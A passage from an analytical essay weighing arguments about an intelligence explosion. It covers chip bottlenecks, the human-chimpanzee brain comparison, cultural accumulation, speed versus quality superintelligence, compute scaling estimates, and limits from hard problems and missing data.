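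For AI, the most important objection concerns chips. A commenter on Binder's series thought that cutting-edge chip production might be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories than it otherwise would. He admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail, and that his tables might obscure the problem by counting chips as part of a larger industry.

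His reply works better for the economy as a whole than for an intelligence explosion. Excavators and steel mills can probably use older chips, which another commenter thought would be much easier to produce in bulk. AI research needs as much computing power as it can get, so if advanced chips double every three years while everything else doubles every year, chip production still limits the intelligence explosion. The 300,000-fold expansion that Davidson and colleagues think possible on Earth is about 18 doublings. Chip production would grow that much in about two years if it doubled every six weeks, in 21 years at Binder's doubling time of 14 months, and in more than half a century if it doubled every three years.

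## The gap between humans and other animals

Better software, more chips and more power matter to an intelligence explosion only if they produce more capable minds. People who expect large effects often point to human evolution, the one known case in which a fairly modest change in the brain came before an enormous change in abilities.

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and they still share most of their DNA and the same basic brain layout. The human brain is just three to four times as large, yet only humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. A threefold difference is about half an order of magnitude, while estimates of how far AI software could improve range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. If so small a difference in brain size mattered that much in apes, a few more orders of magnitude might produce minds that outclass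 humans as thoroughly as humans outclass chimpanzees.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that minor changes in brain size and wiring had major consequences for our ancestors, so he expects the much larger changes possible in machines to have even greater ones. He also suspects that humans are close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Our ancestors started one because they were the first species able to, and nothing suggests they were especially well suited to it.

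### How much the brains differ

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. By this method, she found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and she estimates that a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. She describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size.

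Size can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a better comparison, and humans have about 16 billion neurons there. Using a different counting method, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a pilot whale has about 37 billion. Whales were unlikely to build cities anyway, since they have no hands and can't light fires, but their neuron count shows that having many neurons isn't enough.

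Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an upright ape that lived about three million years ago, had been enough to make a human, he would expect the change to have taken much less time.

If brain size explains most of the gap between apes and humans, a company might get a similar jump by making a model three times larger. Companies have already scaled up their models by far more than that, and no single threefold step has brought anything like the change from ape to human. If algorithms explain most of the gap, someone has to discover the right ones for AI, and we can't infer from the analogy how hard that is.

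Yudkowsky argues from the brain's energy use that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile during human evolution. A human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Human brains instead grew as the species evolved. The Jevons paradox in economics is similar: when lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on electricity.

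He concludes that larger brains were advantageous throughout the period, and that human intelligence didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware. This counts against the "fizzle" view, at least the version in which each further gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power. He acknowledges that it doesn't give a number for how much ability a doubling of brain size adds.

It is also unclear why human brains stopped growing at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Larger heads make childbirth more dangerous, which could have stopped growth even if larger brains would have been much more intelligent. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so Yudkowsky doubts that there was strong recent evolutionary pressure for larger brains. Perhaps extra intelligence no longer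 led to many more surviving children. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

Differences among living people don't settle the matter either. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that correlation. Some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

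The argument from these facts to a fast takeoff depends on the difference between natural selection and a mind that improves itself. Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved. Yudkowsky argues that it still produced steady gains, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If a designer of constant ability can make steady progress, he reasons, a mind that redesigns itself should make accelerating progress. He expects such a mind either to get stuck early or to take off quickly, with only a narrow range in between.

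He admits that the comparison of the two steps is very oversimplified. More fundamentally, problems that are easy for evolution may not be easy for engineers, so the steady gains in the fossil record don't give a value for β, the rate at which discoveries in AI research get harder.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

A second part of the argument is that differences in intelligence among humans are tiny on the scale of possible brain designs. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes a diagram from his lectures, a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein looks like the whole range of intelligence, he says, because in everyday life we only deal with other humans. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius.

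Bostrom uses the same picture to predict that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly be harder and take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. If he is right, AI could pass through the human range so quickly that people would hardly see it at human level.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right." Yudkowsky was astonished because he had grown up on science fiction with planet-sized computers, though he concedes that fictional computers aren't evidence.

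Hofstadter had a point. The line measures how much brain designs differ, while most people care about differences in ability. The species analogy depends on a small difference in design producing a large difference in ability, since a chimpanzee also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, but only people have landed on the Moon. By the same reasoning, a small difference in design between two people doesn't show that their abilities are close. Einstein found general relativity, and a million people of below-average ability might never have found it.

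Distance along the line also doesn't determine how long an AI takes to cover it. A chess program first beat a human in a tournament in 1967, against an ordinary amateur, and a program first won a match against the world champion in 1997. AI therefore took 30 years to cross the human range in chess, although it has crossed that range much faster in other skills.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single line. An AI system may fail at tasks that look obvious to people and still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that it has broad ability. An AI could pass Einstein in one field years before it reached the village idiot in another, so there may be no particular week in which it crosses the human range.

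### Apes against toddlers

Tests of young children can help show how far individual humans exceed apes before much schooling. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes the 16 tasks. Some concern the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as someone moves it, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others concern other minds, such as copying a demonstrator who shakes a reward out of a tube, or following a person's gaze.

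On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. A brain three times larger, or at least growing toward that size, gave the children no measurable advantage over the chimpanzees with objects but a very large one in learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have special skills for acquiring culture, rather than simply more general intelligence.

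The result is less decisive than it looks, because the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, with most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would do far better on the physical tasks, though partly because of what others have taught them. The social tasks also favoured the children, since humans gave the demonstrations and cues, and an ape may be worse at learning from a human than from another ape.

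Later studies suggest that the tests don't distinguish well between brains of different sizes. Old World monkeys do about as well as apes on most of them, despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds whose brains weigh about 15 grams. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but equally well on the social ones. If a raven can match a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a toddler is weak evidence of what a larger brain can eventually do. The children's lead on the social tasks is harder to dismiss, because none of the other species came close to it.

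### Culture as the explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet because they accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individual humans aren't nearly clever enough to reinvent what they inherit.

One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north and died on the way back in 1861. They ran short of food and ate nardoo, a fern that destroys vitamin B1 in the body unless it is prepared properly. Local Aboriginal people ate it regularly and knew how to prepare it. The explorers had normal human brains and a strong reason to work out the method, but they didn't know that the preparation mattered.

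Groups can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

The timing of human achievements fits this account well. The brain volumes below are rough averages.

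| Time before the present | Species | Brain volume | What they could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million years | *Australopithecus* | 450 cm³ | Perhaps crude stone tools |
| 1.5 million years | *Homo erectus* | 900 cm³ | Hand axes |
| 300,000 years | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,400 cm³ | Stone-tipped spears |
| 5,500 years | *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 cm³ | Cities and writing |
| Under 60 years | *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 cm³ | A Moon landing |

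Nearly all the growth in human brain size happened more than 300,000 years ago, before nearly all the growth in technology. People living 100,000 years ago probably had about the same innate ability as today's astronauts, but an observer comparing them with chimpanzees would have seen only that they were clever apes who made good spears.

A small improvement in copying may explain why accumulation started so suddenly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses an example based on experiments by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. At 95%, it lasts for about 20. Once skills last long enough for others to build on them, a species can go from almost no accumulation to a great deal. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so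 the number of skills a group can keep may still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

If culture explains most of the gap, the analogy gives much less reason to expect a second jump of the same kind. Companies train language models on a large part of what humans have written down, so a machine with a better brain than ours would start with language and writing, and wouldn't gain what humans gained over chimpanzees.

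### What culture leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously. One of his answers is that culture and individual ability depend on each other. Even if brain implants transferred skills from one chimpanzee to the next, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. So culture needs a brain that can make use of it, and we can't divide the credit for the Moon landing between culture and individual ability as if they were separate contributions.

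Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found some evidence for this link in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatran orangutans solved problems better and explored more cautiously and less roughly. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves to learn better alone. Two species are a small sample, but if the idea is right, culture helps explain how humans became intelligent and does not replace that intelligence.

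Yudkowsky also doubts that humans have fully crossed the threshold. If human communication achieves only 1% of what copies of an AI could achieve by sharing directly, most of the gain might still be to come.

He also gives a counterargument, which is that going from no sharing to 1% might multiply a civilisation's output far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, a thousand minds that share 1% could outcompete a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand that share perfectly couldn't outcompete a hundred million that share 1%. The printing press is some evidence against this pattern, since it only made sharing more efficient and yet seems to have had larger effects than writing or speech. But much of what followed printing may have had other causes.

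Some people propose a threshold of generality instead of communication. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a theorem that any mind at the human level can think any possible thought, so better minds would only be faster. The theorem is inspired by a result from computer science that any computer that passes a fairly low bar can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. But an immortal mouse would pass that bar too. Yudkowsky replies that a person with unlimited paper and patience could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because following the steps of a computation isn't the same as understanding what it is about.

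He is extremely sceptical that all the large thresholds lie in the past, particularly since humans can't rewrite their own brains or copy themselves onto new hardware. His guess that some are still ahead is reasonable, but he admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute it.

### Christiano's argument about selection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument against the analogy in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He accepts that human abilities rose quickly after the split from chimpanzees, but argues that this happened because natural selection hadn't previously favoured those abilities. A chimpanzee's survival doesn't depend on doing science, designing technology or building up a culture, so it would be no surprise if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at these things.

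The intelligence that lets humans take over the world also greatly benefits groups of humans, but natural selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, reward usefulness at every stage, so if an easy change makes a system much more useful, someone will probably make it early. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly continuously. This is why he favours what he calls a slow takeoff, which would still be much faster than most people expect.

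A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* illustrates this with his own education. Suppose he studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. His physics training lets him learn it quickly. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, while his ability in physics, the subject he was working on, would rise steadily. If he had started with algebra, his ability in it would also have risen steadily.

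Ngo isn't convinced by Christiano's explanation that other animals have so little culture because selection doesn't favour it directly. He gives this a 45% chance of being the most important reason. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to a species without strong general and social skills, and 15% to the possibility that it is too complicated for such a species to acquire. Either of these alternatives would mean that abilities can suddenly become useful or attainable once others are in place, whatever the designer wants. Ngo also points out that animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite the same conflict between individual and group, perhaps by starting with close relatives, so it's odd that simple forms of culture didn't spread the same way.

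Even if Christiano is right about chimpanzees, developers might also overlook simple changes. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field largely dismissed for a period after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems. If computing power grows while an idea is neglected, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone takes it up. Developers may also fail to reward the abilities they want, instead training a system on tasks that are easy to score and hoping that broader ability follows. That ability could then arrive as suddenly as it did in humans.

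The commenter replies that Christiano's argument only requires developers to keep choosing the more useful system, not to be clever. That seems right for a commercial product, because developers can see whether it helps customers. It's less clear for research ability, because a system might become much better at long, original projects while its developers were testing it on short tasks with known answers.

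Ngo put a 50% chance on there being simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance on developers continually pursuing all the simple, powerful changes to their systems. Readers disagreed about whether the first claim, if true, would support a fast takeoff or a slow one. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, partly because he thought the discussion covered a small share of what matters.

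In a later debate, Yudkowsky's main answer to Christiano was about what kinds of mind are possible. Whatever selection favoured, it produced brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other humans but could also design nuclear reactors, a skill that had never helped anyone's ancestors survive. He infers that there must be some way to gain many abilities at once with a limited number of genetic changes. Christiano's argument is compatible with this, because it is about whether AI developers would find such a change in one step, after a long period of building much less useful systems.

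Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that we shouldn't infer a sudden jump in AI from the human one. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes can't record it. Culture gave humans another way to pass on what they learned. AI developers don't face that bottleneck, since they can copy a trained network exactly, continue training it, or use its outputs to train the next one. An AI that suddenly became able to pass on its knowledge therefore wouldn't make a gain comparable to that of early humans, because less of its learning was being lost beforehand.

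AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* compares AI with other technologies instead of animals. It defines a discontinuity as an advance well above the past trend and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Large discontinuities are extremely rare, and AI Impacts hasn't found an argument that makes one much more likely for AI, though it regards the matter as open. Ngo objects that AI differs from most technologies because its developers understand little of its low-level design and its main input gets cheaper exponentially. But human evolution isn't obviously a closer match, since it had no developers or customers.

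### Possible, powerful and abrupt

People use the comparison with chimpanzees to support three separate conclusions: that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible, that small changes to a mind can have large effects, and that the transition to superintelligence will be abrupt.

Comparing humans with other animals gives decent but indirect support for the claim that minds smarter than ours are possible, since the comparison only includes minds below ours. Humans built a civilisation soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, and the first species to cross a threshold is unlikely to be far beyond it. Human brains also have to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A computer has none of these limits. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best possible design, but none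 of this shows how far above us the best design is.

The second conclusion has the best support, with some qualifications. The "small" change took up to six million years of separate evolution, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Its large effects also depended on hundreds of thousands of years, millions of cooperating people and a lucky combination of hands, speech and climate. Most changes to brains have had no such effect. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, by most estimates, but left no cities. So the analogy shows that a modest change can transform what a species can do, but it gives no reason to expect this from any particular change.

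Support for the third is weak, mainly because nobody knows how to convert the timescale of human history into one for AI. The 12,000 years from the first farms to the present are about 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. The same share of the 70 years since AI became a field of research is about seven weeks, which would suggest a fast takeoff. But those 12,000 years also span nearly 500 human generations, and hardly anyone before the industrial era would have noticed much technological change in a lifetime. The pace depended on how quickly people could invent things, teach them and feed themselves. AI systems may do the first two much faster, but the evidence for that has to come from computers, since comparing humans with chimpanzees provides none.

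## What more computation buys

A company whose effective compute grows a million-fold can use the gain to run its AI faster, run more copies of it, or train a more capable system. Bostrom calls the extreme versions speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

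### Speed, copies and quality

Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before. If a proof takes 100 years of consecutive thought, a mathematician who thinks 100 times faster can finish it in a year, which 100 mathematicians working at normal speed can't do.

Speed can't replace ability, though. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. A fast thinker also has to wait for the rest of the world. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, the field might progress only 50 times faster, partly because they would have to settle for smaller experiments.

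The combined ability of many copies of an AI doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to their number either. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their abilities poorly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. But this was only one game, and copies of an AI could share much more than words.

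In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's rough estimates for Forethought, 30 times as many AI researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, while the same researchers thinking 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. The gap comes from assuming that parallel researchers duplicate each other's work and faster ones don't.

Davidson and Houlden give model quality even more weight. They estimate that if a company finds a training method that is twice as efficient and uses it to train a better model, this helps AI research as much as having four times as many copies of the old model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about three times as many, and studies of human productivity suggest nearly six. They call these estimates speculative.

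### Greenblatt's conversion

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates all three gains in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* For AI that can already do all AI research, he guesses that each further tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations higher quality. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above about 2,700th, and someone five above roughly first.

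| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.2 standard deviations |
| Million-fold | 700 times | 4 times | 7 standard deviations |
| Trillion-fold | 500,000 times | 15 times | 14 standard deviations |

The last row applies his rates well beyond the case he discusses. In the middle row, extra copies and speed together provide only about 2,800 times as much thinking, and the rest of the million-fold gain improves the quality of the thinking.

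Greenblatt guesses that a company could at first run 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Only a factor of five of that speed comes from faster thinking. Another factor of three comes from working without breaks, and the rest from better coordination and from handing easy work to cheaper models. After a million-fold gain, the company would have 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion workers. He thinks they would have about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as thoroughly as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing would.

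Davidson and Houlden report the same conversion from a slightly different starting point. In their version, 30,000 top experts at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times. Each of the 30 million is about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one.

The quality figure is the hardest to defend. Greenblatt bases it partly on exams, where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 (the SAT) to 1.9 (AP calculus) standard deviations with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, apparently with about ten times as much reinforcement learning at each step. But all these tests have known answers, and a standard deviation on an exam may be worth much less in original research. Greenblatt gets a higher estimate, two to six standard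 deviations per tenfold gain, when he extrapolates from the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. He gives this less weight because he expects automated research to continue the trend seen in machine learning, at least initially.

Results beyond the human range depend mainly on how one extrapolates. Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, where each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. After a million-fold gain, the AI would match the best person from a million Earths in a typical research field. In the version based on standard deviations, it would match the best from more than 10²¹ Earths. He prefers standard deviations above the human level, but doesn't take the comparison literally, since human brains could never vary that much. The two versions give similar answers for people who exist, so we can't use data about people to determine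 which is right for machines far more capable than people.

Greenblatt also warns that extra quality may soon stop mattering in some fields. The best AI researchers achieve far more than the median researcher, which suggests that returns to quality don't diminish within the human range, but they could diminish just above it.

### Measured gains

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training computation grows. In their formula, the error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times more computation therefore cuts the error by 11%, and a million times more cuts it in half. Later formulas add a minimum error, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that makes half the error might be slightly or enormously more useful.

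Board games give a clearer measure, because programs can play each other. In 2021, Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. The same result would follow if each player drew a number of random strategies proportional to its computation, and the player with the best strategy won.

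A program can also use computation during the game, to look further ahead. Jones found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more computation during play. For reasoning models, results since 2024 suggest that ten times more reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as letting the models think three times longer. The extra training can still be worth its price, because a company pays for it once, whereas longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

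AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go only by playing against itself. According to Redwood Research, one version went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computation as it had by hour 15. The final, larger version seems to have needed more computation to pass the same levels. Crossing this range in about a day was possible because researchers had already spent decades finding a method that worked.

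For more general work, one measure of an AI's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete. The title of the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives the rough relationship. At that rate, a million-fold increase in training compute would lengthen tasks about 16,000-fold, from one hour to nearly eight years of full-time work. However, software was also improving as training runs grew. If software contributed as much as computation, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI progress in general, the fivefold gain took a hundredfold increase in effective compute, tenfold from each. A million-fold increase in effective compute would then lengthen a one-hour task only to about three working weeks.

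Past returns also may not continue. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* left open whether larger pretraining runs had mostly stopped helping or companies hadn't scaled them up enough. At the time, GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, and its reinforcement learning may have been poor. If larger runs do help less, each further tenfold increase in effective compute would add less capability than past ones did.

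### The choice of scale

Chess ratings can make the same progress look slow or fast. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With about 99 points per doubling of computing power, as in the Stockfish data, a program that gets more and more computation does as follows against an opponent that never changes.

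| Computing power | Rating lead | Ratio of points won to points lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 270 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 4,500 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If computing power doubles every year, the same games give a rating that rises in a straight line, a ratio of points that grows exponentially, and a score that levels off just below 100%. Takeoff depends on how much research a system gets done, and nobody has a rating for that.

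*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily over a year from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, its intelligence is 2 halfway through the year, 10 when I reaches 0.9, and infinite at the end. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. The infinity on the second scale is harmless, like the infinite time to failure of a machine that never fails.

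A self-improving machine would also need a scale for intelligence, because it has to judge whether each change made it better. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He notes that the science of testing for intelligence above the human range is at an early stage. An AI can still check narrower things, such as whether its successor trains faster, but it might then improve only those things.

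### Problems that stay hard

Some problems take so much longer to solve as they get bigger that even a trillion-fold gain in computing speed barely helps. For example, each on-off switch added to a combination lock doubles the time needed to try every combination. A computer a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, and one a trillion times faster can handle about 40 more.

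The writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of growth to argue against a runaway. Computers have become trillions of times cheaper since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Doubling the ability multiplies the result by √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

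Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could at least copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, as Naam assumes, r is 0.5, and progress slows in percentage terms but never stops, which is a milder result than he suggests. We can't determine whether r is 0.5 from the mathematics of other hard problems, because r is a property of AI research.

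Gwern replies more generally that exact solutions are rarely necessary. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and known methods that guarantee the best route can take exponentially longer as the list grows. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Naam also mentioned protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold.

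Approximation works less well for chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half. Making the forecast's grid twice as fine takes about 16 times as much computation, because it doubles the number of points in each of three dimensions and the number of time steps. If this halves the initial error, a million times as much computation adds about a week to the forecast, and a trillion times as much adds about two weeks. These gains also depend on weather stations and satellites improving just as much.

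Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a cyclist can't calculate which way an unsteady bicycle will fall in ten seconds, but can keep it upright with small movements of the handlebars. But control requires quick feedback and a way to act on the system, and nobody yet has either on the scale of a hurricane.

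Computation can't replace missing data either. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, even a perfect reasoner needs about 2,000 tosses to estimate this to within roughly one percentage point. Similarly, Hutter notes that a mind sped up while its surroundings stay the same gets more time to think about each observation. This should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with so little information. A faster mind would also still have to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year drug trial.

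### When a small advantage is enough

Gwern argues that even if more computation improves performance only slightly, a slight advantage can be decisive. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, while the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. By the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score is 94%. If we ignore draws, Carlsen's chance of winning falls from 6% in a single game to about 0.2% in a five-game match.

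Small gains also multiply when success takes many steps. If a research project has ten stages and an AI does each one 10% better, the final result can be 2.6 times as good. Gwern's other examples include an investor who beats the market by 1% a year and a horse that wins by a fraction of a second.

These are good answers to the claim that diminishing returns make AI harmless, but most of the examples are contests, in which the winner only has to beat a rival. Curing a disease isn't a contest, so a slightly better drug design doesn't help if only a much better one would work. Similarly, an advantage that wins nearly every chess match might speed up AI research very little.

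### Speed explosion or intelligence explosion

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources rapidly increase, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far above the human level. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computation speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems slower. If it adds more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, though a larger society may invent things faster. People outside would see the activity speed up until they could no longer follow it.

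Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone being able to observe it. That seems too strong for minds that act on the physical world, since people could notice the factories an AI designs without following its reasoning. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. This would rule out the software loop, but he gives little argument for it.

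Hutter then asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a player who never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take an infeasible amount of computation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure that averages an agent's success over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and AIXI, the ideal agent of the "Universal AI" theory, has the highest score, which real machines can only approach.

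A limit of this kind rules out infinite intelligence, but an explosion is still possible because humans may be far below the limit. Hutter doubts that people are already close to it but can't exclude the possibility. If they are, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but people could still understand them. He also says that near the limit, a tiny difference in score might still decide which agent survives, much as a split second can decide a race.

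### Chollet's argument about environments

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. If the environment is the bottleneck, improving only the brain achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory more productive.

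Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is a trivial fact about random problems, with no useful implications for AI. Yudkowsky illustrated the objection with coin tosses. A simple rule that predicts the next toss from earlier ones learns any bias in the coin within a few hundred tosses. The rule does no better than guessing if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns, so some methods work better than others across a very wide range of problems.

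Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that even Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the careers of geniuses about a machine with such advantages. In response to Chollet's octopus example, he suggests that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He accepts that any mind needs some experience, but doesn't see why an AI should need decades of it when days might be enough.

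His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which after three days of playing against itself surpassed everything humans had learned about Go. This refutes the idea that human performance sets the limit for machines. It's weaker evidence against Chollet's claim about environments, because AlphaGo Zero had an ideal one. The rules of Go fit into a short program, so a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each. Programming and mathematics offer something similar, but nobody has a comparable simulator of the human body or a national economy. To master medicine or politics, an AI would have to learn far more from existing records and slow experience in the world.

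## How long the climb would take

The length of a climb depends on how far there is to go and how fast progress is at each level along the way. Ord writes this as a formula. If a system at level A improves at the rate f(A), the time it needs to get from A₀ to A′ is

t = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to A′

Each small step of the climb takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that height, and the total time is the sum over all the steps. A higher ceiling only changes A′, so it cannot shorten the climb. Whether it adds two weeks or 30 years depends on how fast progress still is near the top.

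### The same distance at different speeds

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought has a simple rule for the speed. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns to research, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of AI labour suddenly doubles. It is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed stock of chips.

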